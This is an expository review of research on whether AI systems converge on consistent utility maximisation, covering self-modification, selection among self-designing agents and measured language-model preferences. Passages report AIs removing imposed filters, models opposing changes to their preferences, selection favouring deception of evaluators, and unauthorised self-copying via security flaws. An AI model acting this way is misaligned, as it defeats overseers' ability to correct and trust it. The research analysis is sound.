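To exploit an AI's preferences, someone has to know what they are, want to exploit them, and have the means to do so. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. A person who wants the AI's money could also lie to it, threaten it, or trade shares with it using better information. Consistent preferences wouldn't prevent any of this. Bales therefore suggests that developers might protect an AI better by improving its understanding of financial markets than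 by making its preferences consistent.

Consistency also takes computing power, as Omohundro acknowledged. Bales notes that an AI can make the computation manageable by describing the world in less detail, but it then ignores differences that may matter.

Omohundro could reply that the agent that drives in circles wastes its money without anyone exploiting it. Bales also concedes that AIs might exploit each other in ways that people cannot, for example by reading each other's code. An AI surrounded by such rivals would have much more to gain from consistency than a company board does.

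Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete consistency probably outweigh the benefits. This still leaves the weaker prediction that the threat of exploitation will push AIs closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them.

### Weaknesses that seldom matter

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) proposes that even a superintelligent system could keep a serious weakness in its reasoning. Casper calls a weakness an Achilles heel if people can introduce it through design or training, it persists over time, it causes failures in rare situations, and it does little or no harm in ordinary ones.

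In one of Casper's examples, a predictor has a copy of an AI's code, and the AI may choose one of two boxes. The predictor puts $3 in the box it expects the AI to leave and a $1 penalty in the box it expects the AI to take. Suppose the AI uses causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it would cause. The contents are already in place, so the AI's choice cannot affect them. If the AI thinks each box is equally likely to contain the $3, it values each round at ½ × $3 − ½ × $1, or $1, so it keeps playing and loses $1 every time.

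This AI is maximising expected utility as it understands it. Its mistake is in how it estimates the results of its choice, so a rewrite that only made its preferences consistent would not fix this. An AI with this flaw could still do well at everything else if it never met such a predictor.

The weakness may not persist in an AI that can rewrite itself. Casper notes that in a related puzzle, an agent using causal decision theory would want to replace that theory in advance. An AI that expected to face the box game might do the same. The paper surveys possible weaknesses but reports no system that kept one while improving itself. Casper makes a good case that high performance in ordinary situations is weak evidence of consistency in unusual ones.

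Some of these weaknesses could be useful to people. Casper's list includes a willingness to be switched off, which would usually conflict with an AI's present goals.

### Which repair should an inconsistent agent choose?

Suppose an AI does decide to repair a circular preference. Omohundro's agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking, and the choice of which to reverse determines whether the agent's successor settles in Palo Alto, San Francisco or Berkeley.

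The agent can't use its own preferences to find the best of the three successors. It prefers the one that settles in San Francisco to the one that settles in Palo Alto, the one that settles in Berkeley to the one that settles in San Francisco, and so on round the same circle. But if it only compares each successor with staying where it is, the answer depends on where it starts:

| Present location | Successor it prefers to staying put | Preference that it reverses |
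|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | Settles in San Francisco | Berkeley over San Francisco |
| San Francisco | Settles in Berkeley | Palo Alto over Berkeley |
| Berkeley | Settles in Palo Alto | San Francisco over Palo Alto |

Bales points out a drawback to this kind of repair. The successor that settles in San Francisco would pay to get there from Berkeley, but the original agent would have paid to go the other way. By the original agent's standards, the successor would be spending money to make things worse.

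The agent could instead become indifferent between all three cities, or it could delete its preference for Berkeley over San Francisco and put nothing in its place. After the deletion, it would still prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and Petersen's rule would protect it from sure losses. But its preferences would be neither complete nor transitive, so it would not be an expected-utility maximiser.

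Some changes do not help. If the agent merely became indifferent between Palo Alto and San Francisco, a taxi driver could take it to San Francisco for free, then charge it for rides to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto.

Katja Grace accepts that coherence theorems don't prove that an AI will pursue goals, but argues that they still describe a force in that direction. Her argument fits the software assistant that bought gym memberships, which was failing by its own standards. Both the assistant and its owner would therefore have a reason to change how it made choices.

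The agent in Palo Alto likewise loses money on every round trip, and any of the three successors that settle in one city would avoid that loss. If the agent cares about the money, it has a reason to choose one of them. The size of the loss determines how strong this reason is, but not which city the agent should settle in. Two agents with the same circular preferences could therefore become consistent in different ways if they were in different cities when they first examined themselves. Even if we could reliably predict that an AI will become consistent, we could infer little from that about what it will then want.

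### Judging a rewrite by present goals

An AI that already has a consistent utility function can use it to judge a proposed rewrite of itself. Omohundro expected such an AI to reject almost any change to its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed this claim mathematically and found that it holds only if the AI evaluates the future in a particular way.

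In one version of their model, the AI makes two choices at each step: what to do in the world, and which utility function its next version will have. It values a possible future by

u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + …,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories of its actions and observations up to each step. The function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. The AI's choice depends on which utility function it uses for u and on how it expects its later versions to behave.

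Everitt and colleagues describe an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets the AI type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose the AI has ten games left, wins 60 per cent of its games, and would stop trying to win if it used the command. The table ignores discounting.

| How the AI evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
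|---|---|---|---|
| By its present utility function, expecting its later versions to stop trying | 6 | 0 | Keep |
| By its present utility function, assuming that its later versions will play as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Replace |

Everitt and colleagues prove that an AI of the first kind never makes a change that leads to worse behaviour as judged by its current utility function. It doesn't need a special penalty for rewriting itself, and it can still make harmless improvements, such as speeding up its code. They warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build an AI of one of the other two kinds.

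The proof supports Omohundro's claim that some rational systems would stay rational. It doesn't show that other systems would become rational, because the AI in the model has a utility function from the start.

The result is also relevant to whether an AI would remove limits that people placed on it. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) describes an AI trader that copies a profit-maximiser, except that it makes no trade when the profit-maximiser would break the law. The trader's utility function depends on its actions as well as its profits, and this need not make it exploitable. The post suggests that self-improvement would not inevitably remove such limits. It compares rules that people resent with rules that feel like part of who they are, and acknowledges that we may not be able to tell which kind an AI has.

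Everitt and colleagues' result suggests where the difference would lie. If an AI values only profit and a separate filter blocks its illegal trades, the AI has a reason to remove the filter. If its utility function counts illegal trades by any of its later versions as worthless, it has a reason to keep the limit. (This requires counting actions as part of outcomes, which makes it easier for any behaviour to qualify as maximising expected utility.)

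### Changing goals to influence others

Everitt and colleagues assume that what the AI observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This rules out cases where other agents can see its utility function and treat the AI differently as a result. Omohundro had allowed for one such case, in which an AI gives itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that there are many more.

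In one of their examples, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Suppose the AI gains 100 if she does and 20 if she doesn't, and loses 30 by giving the reward. Once Alice has treated it well, the AI would do better to break its promise. Alice expects this, so she treats it badly and it gets only 20. But if the AI first gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, and Alice can see that it has done so, she treats it well, and the AI gives the reward and ends up with 70.

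The AI could not get the same result by keeping its promise without changing its utility function. Alice has to believe in advance that it will pay, and she believes this because she can see the new utility function. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AI will usually change its goals only if the change is an improvement by its *old* goals, it cares how others treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its utility function.

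The AI maximises expected utility both before and after the change, but with different utility functions. An observer who assumed it always wanted as much as possible for itself could explain why it made itself trustworthy, but not why it then paid Alice.

The best self-modification depends on the other agents present. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. If it meets another agent like itself, both get nothing.

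A series of such changes can also turn an AI against its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine one AI that values only paperclips and another that values only thumbtacks. They form an alliance and agree to value both equally, because they expect this to produce more of both. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared values, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The first AI now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it approved each change at the time. It could have prevented this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal.

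Miller and colleagues suggest that in a very competitive world, every AI could gain a small advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, one suited to influencing other AIs. This would be an exception, since self-modification usually leaves terminal values alone. The argument relies on stories and simple games, so it shows that such changes are possible but not how common they would be. An AI would also serve its old goals better if it could convincingly pretend to have changed, and others would know this. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change.

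### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, even when nobody else is involved. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose a robot does everything it should to win at chess until noon, when it loses that goal and starts to neglect the game. It never fails to take suitable means to a goal it has at the time.

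They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually rational. They claim only that giving it up isn't irrational.

A natural reply is that rewriting oneself is an action. If the robot presses a button at 11.59 that will end its interest in chess at noon, it does so while it still wants to win, knowing that it will win fewer games as a result. By its goal at that moment, pressing the button is a clear mistake. The timing argument is more convincing when a goal changes without a decision, as people's interests sometimes do. Even then, a robot that saw the change coming would have a reason to prevent it.

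Southan and colleagues separate rationality about means from rationality about ends, which concerns whether an agent has good reasons for its goals. Someone who believes that cruelty is wrong may have a reason not to become a person who enjoys it. But as a LessWrong discussion of the paper explains, the usual argument that AIs will preserve their goals doesn't assume moral truths, so it cannot rely on such reasons. That answer doesn't help with the button, because the robot's reason for leaving it alone is its wish to win future games, not a moral belief.

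Even if the robot maximises expected utility by its present goal, it may replace that goal if it cares too little about the future. Suppose that replacing its utility function would free memory worth 0.01 of a win to it today, but would reduce its expected wins by 0.6 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future loss is worth 0.6 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 5.4 wins, so the robot keeps its goal. With a discount factor of 0.01, the loss is worth only about 0.006 of a win, so the robot makes the change.

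## Selection among AI systems and the preferences of trained models

Natural selection and self-modification can act on the same systems. If AI systems design their own successors, and people give some successors more computing power than others, each new program is both a rewrite of its parent and a competitor for resources. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) works out which lineages would come to dominate.

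### Harris's tree of programs

Genetic mutations are mostly small and random, and a later one can reverse an earlier one. But an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it, and the design process would almost never return to an old program, because the number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits. Harris therefore places programs on a tree that branches forever. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each of its possible successors. People can't set these probabilities, but they decide how much computing to give each program's successors, and this amount is the program's fitness.

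In each generation, a lineage's computing grows by a factor equal to the average fitness of its members. If F₁, F₂ and so on are these averages, the founder's *lineage exponent* is the value that

(F₁ × F₂ × … × F_T)^(1/T)

approaches as the number of generations T grows. It is a geometric mean across generations of the arithmetic mean within each one, like the long-run growth rates of animal types.

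An invented example shows how the better performer can lose. A sprinter has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1.5. A builder has fitness 2. In each later generation, half of its successors have fitness 0 and half have fitness 4, so the average stays at 2. The table shows how much computing each lineage has if both start with one unit.

| Generation | Sprinter's lineage | Builder's lineage |
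|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 8 |
| 10 | 115 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 6,651 | 1,048,576 |

The sprinter's lineage exponent is 1.5 and the builder's is 2. The sprinter's good start does not affect its exponent, because a single factor makes no difference to an average over infinitely many generations.

For the same reason, the model favours programs that risk designing a failed successor for a small chance of designing one whose line grows faster. Suppose one program always designs a successor whose line grows by a factor of 1.9 per generation. Another has a 1 per cent chance of designing a successor whose line doubles each generation, and otherwise designs a program that fails. If both programs are equally common at first, the second program's descendants fall far behind but take the lead after 90 generations.

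This assumes a very large population. A single program of the second kind would probably leave no working successor. The model also leaves out shared risks, such as a chip shortage that hits every copy of a program at once, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier arguments for caution about them.

### When fitness rises

According to a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, average fitness never falls if offspring are exact copies of their parents. This isn't guaranteed when programs design their successors. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program can design only one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last. People have no fitter alternative to select, so fitness can fall towards zero.

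A program's ordinary ability to copy itself doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program of fitness 10 copies itself a tenth of the time and otherwise designs programs that fail. The number of working copies stays the same from one generation to the next (10 × 0.1 = 1), so this program loses to one of fitness 2 that always copies itself. Experiments with viruses have found a similar effect, called "survival of the flattest", in which a moderately fit type whose mutants usually survive can beat a fitter type whose mutants usually die.

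Harris proves a stronger result for *locked* copies, which can produce only further copies of themselves. In the example, locked copies of the first program would multiply by 10 in every generation. If every program has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a locked copy, and the fitness that programs can reach has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. Locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves, also come to make up nearly the whole population. Without the upper limit, a large share of each generation can keep failing, even while average fitness reaches ever higher peaks.

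The same process can increase traits that nobody wants. Suppose capability can add up to 3 to a program's fitness, and deceiving the people who evaluate it can add up to 1. Harris assumes that the two contributions add and that programs pass them on independently. Under the conditions for locked copies, both contributions then approach their maximum, because a program needs both maximums to reach a fitness of 4. Over 20 generations, a lineage with fitness 4 would outgrow a lineage of honest programs with fitness 3 by a factor of about 315.

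Harris suggests deciding fitness by automated performance tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators. The proposal is sensible but limited, because the test designers would have to express everything they care about as a score.

Harris's model supports few conclusions about preferences. Harris treats the design of a successor as a mechanical result of a program's code, and deliberately avoids attributing intentions to the program. Two programs with the same fitness and the same chances of designing each successor therefore do equally well, even if one calculates expected utilities and the other follows a list of rules. Circular preferences matter only if they reduce a program's computing resources or make its designs worse. The model also leaves out all interaction between lineages, so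 no program can exploit another's inconsistencies.

A program's reasons for deceiving people are equally uncertain. It might do so to get more computing power for its descendants or to win more chess games, or because it inherited a habit that helped its ancestors.

### Two working systems

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program that would not need selection. His paper *Goedel Machines* argues that the program, which can rewrite any part of itself, would make the best possible rewrites within the limits that the logician Kurt Gödel discovered on what a formal system can prove. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the program changes its code only after proving that the change increases expected utility. Because the program has a utility function from the start, the proposal doesn't explain how a system without one would acquire one.

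Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help. They started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a short program that let it run commands and edit files. The system then went through 80 rounds of three steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few existing children.
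2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python software, the original agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks and the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements also worked with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

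The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two agents that scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only the top scorer would have ended that line, much as a short-sighted investor in Harris's model would back the sprinter. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the archive, so that each agent modified the latest working version. This did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

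A team at the Saudi university KAUST went further with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also in 2025. They had found that an agent's own test score doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes their solution, which is to judge each agent by the results of its *clade*, the branch of the family tree that descends from it.

Suppose each agent attempts 20 tasks. Agent X solves 10, and its four children solve 6 each. Agent Y solves 8, and its four children solve 11 each. X has the better score of its own, but Y's clade (Y and its children) has solved 52 tasks out of 100 and X's only 34, so Y looks like the better parent. To choose a parent, the system draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's record makes plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw, which gives agents with short records a chance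 of being chosen.

On both benchmarks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced better coding agents than earlier self-improving systems did, and it used less processor time. One agent, developed with the small model GPT-5 mini and then run with GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another version of SWE-bench. The team also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-run potential of every clade would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's machine.

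These systems combine self-modification with selection, but they give little evidence about attitudes to risk or terminal values. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the language model never changes. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. People wrote the rule for picking parents, and the agents couldn't alter it. A consistent ranking of gambles would have spread only if it had helped agents write better code.

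### Breeding and wild selection

Both systems resemble a breeding programme, with a benchmark in place of the breeder's judgement. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that AI development as a whole may also resemble breeding. They were responding to Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which argues that evolutionary forces will determine which AIs people copy and which they abandon, and that the resulting AIs will have undesirable traits. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the three usual conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

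Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Selection in the wild usually produces selfish animals, because survival and resources help almost any animal to reproduce. But breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or stopping them from reproducing. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems were domesticated in this sense when the paper was written, since GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

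Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But in such cases the danger comes from what the people doing the selecting want.

AI development also differs from wild evolution in how new designs arise. Companies copy each other's ideas, so an AI system can inherit features from many lineages at once. Engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change, which lets them make large improvements in one step. Boudry and Friederich expect that AIs in charge of their own development would have foresight too, as Omohundro argued, so selection need not be blind even then. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs would probably become selfish and domineering if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations.

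Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not have the same effect. They note that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its designers understand it poorly.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeding can go wrong as well, because breeders have to judge a complicated AI by its behaviour in tests, which can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and made unauthorised copies by exploiting security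 flaws. They say these abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin, but don't attribute the abilities themselves to evolution.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though he accepts that doing so carries some risk. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add the practical objection that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

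The evidence of self-copying makes domestication look less secure than Boudry and Friederich first suggested, but their main point, that the three conditions for natural selection do not determine which traits will spread, still holds. It applies to consistency as much as to selfishness. While people control which AIs are copied, selection favours consistent choices only as far as customers and developers notice inconsistent ones. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two hotels may never learn that it would have had circular preferences among three. In an open ecosystem, a rival program might look for such preferences and profit from them.

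### How gradient training differs

A language model gets most of its dispositions from gradient training, which is neither selection among lineages nor self-modification. Developers begin with one network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each batch of examples, they calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's performance, then shift all the parameters slightly to improve it.

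The network doesn't reproduce or compete with other networks during this process, and it doesn't decide which changes to accept. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Selection among lineages begins when companies compare finished models and build on the most successful ones. Self-modification begins when a model helps write the code or choose the data for its successor and judges the options by its own goals.

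Gradient training shares a limitation with natural selection. It corrects a flaw only if the flaw affects performance on the training examples, so a circular preference that no example brings out can remain. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find such flaws by examining itself.

Training might still produce consistent preferences because, as Robson argued for animals, a utility function is simpler than a long list of instructions. A general scale of value may be easier to learn than a separate answer for each pair of options when a network uses the same parameters for every question. This is a conjecture about why trained models might be consistent, and experiments are needed to establish whether they are.

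### Testing whether language models maximise expected utility

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, changing the order of the options and allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers.

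Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The more reliably the model picks x over y, the further apart their utilities are.

Suppose every outcome has a variance of ½, so that the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. If a model picks a horse over a bicycle 84 per cent of the time, and the bicycle over a kayak 69 per cent of the time, the utilities are 1.5 for the horse, 0.5 for the bicycle and 0 for the kayak. An even chance of the horse or the kayak has an expected utility of 0.75. If the model values gambles at their expected utility, and the gamble has the same variance, it should choose the gamble over the bicycle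 about 60 per cent of the time. If it chooses the gamble only 31 per cent of the time, the gamble's measured utility is 0, and the error is 0.75.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated this error for gambles with stated odds and found that it was smaller in larger and more capable models. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The error also shrank with capability when the models had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by that candidate's chances. For questions of this kind, the correlation between a model's MMLU score and its error was about −0.68.

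A utility function also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately, and these models expressed more definite preferences between outcomes. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three random outcomes formed a circle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for answers chosen by coin flip. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

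This is substantial evidence that more capable language models come closer to maximising expected utility, at least in their stated preferences. Gradient training produced these models, so the evidence does not directly address whether selection or self-modification would have the same effect.

A model with a small average error could also violate independence systematically. For example, if it slightly undervalued every gamble compared with a sure thing, it could choose as Allais's subjects did. To detect that, researchers would need a test of independence like the one Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues gave macaques.

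The test also depends on how the researchers measured utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices among gambles, while Mazeika and colleagues derived them from how reliably a model picks one sure outcome over another. These scales could differ even in a perfectly consistent agent, which might choose the horse over the bicycle every time because the comparison was easy, even if it cared only a little more about the horse. The two scales agreed more closely in more capable models, which is more surprising than consistency alone.

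Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity while it read a description of the outcome. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They compare this result with the recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons that Robson and Robalino used as evidence of an actual utility scale. The same caution applies to the probes, which show that the information is present in the network but not that the network uses it to choose.

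### What the models' utilities are about

As models became more capable, their utilities also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train the models on much of the same text. Some of the shared values are surprising, such as GPT-4o's answers implying that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

When an outcome consisted of N units of something, such as years of healthy life for a particular person, a function of the form a·log N + b often fitted the utilities very closely. Such a model is risk-averse about these quantities if it values gambles at their expected utility. A trained model can therefore have logarithmic utility without any history of droughts or shared risks. The curve may reflect how people write about such quantities.

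Two further measurements are relevant to the predictions of Hanson and Omohundro. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much they would help an AI spread others like itself. These scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities, with correlations above 0.5 for some models. They also asked the models about futures in which their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument about goals. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A model might also have learned to give this answer from human writing, without reasoning that a reversal would hinder its current goals.

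Developers can change what a model values while leaving it with a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The training reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside the training data. Consistency therefore did not determine the model's values, any more than it did those of the breeder and the epicure.

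### Do the answers depend on the question?

All these results depend on the assumption that a model's answers reveal stable preferences. If rewording the questions changed the ranking, each ranking might be consistent without any single utility function behind the model's behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed the questions in the middle of long software-engineering records. The utilities from different versions of the questions were highly correlated, unlike those from a random baseline, so superficial wording is unlikely to explain the overall rankings. But a high correlation across hundreds of outcomes can hide reversals between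 outcomes of similar value, which are enough to make the preferences circular.

The researchers also average over both orders of the options. This is a reasonable way to estimate a ranking, but it removes one kind of inconsistency before the test begins. Suppose a model always answers "A", whichever outcome appears there. Each outcome then wins half the time, so the model looks indifferent, whereas an observer who saw the two orders separately would say that its preference had reversed.

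The format also forces a model to name one option, even if its preferences are incomplete in the sense that Thornley and Petersen discuss. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model could pick the same option every time out of habit. A better test would be to take two options that a model is split between, improve one slightly, as with the extra $100 for the museum, and check whether the model now reliably chooses the improved one.

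Larger changes to a question can affect a model's answers more than rewording does. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, but Mazeika and colleagues observe that it may deny this when asked directly. They take the choices to reveal hidden values. Alternatively, the model may have learned one way of answering comparisons and another for questions about fairness, and neither may be its real preference. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to watch what a model does when its choices have consequences.

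One of the paper's own results suggests that greater capability may not improve every kind of consistency. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money delayed by n months is proportional to 1/(1 + kn). In more capable models, this curve fitted better and an exponential curve fitted worse.

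Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its plans. If the discount parameter k is 0.1 per month, $1,300 in six months is worth about $813 today, so the agent prefers $1,000 now. But if both payments are delayed by two years, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,300 is worth $325, so it prefers the $1,300. Once the two years have passed, it prefers the $1,000 again. A trader could charge it a small fee to choose the later payment and another to switch back. Exponential discounting prevents this reversal because delaying both payments equally reduces their values by the same proportion.

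The experiment didn't test for such a reversal, because one payment was always immediate. A model might treat a choice between two future payments differently. But if it applied the same curve to both, it could rank outcomes and gambles consistently at any moment and still lose money by reversing its choices over time.
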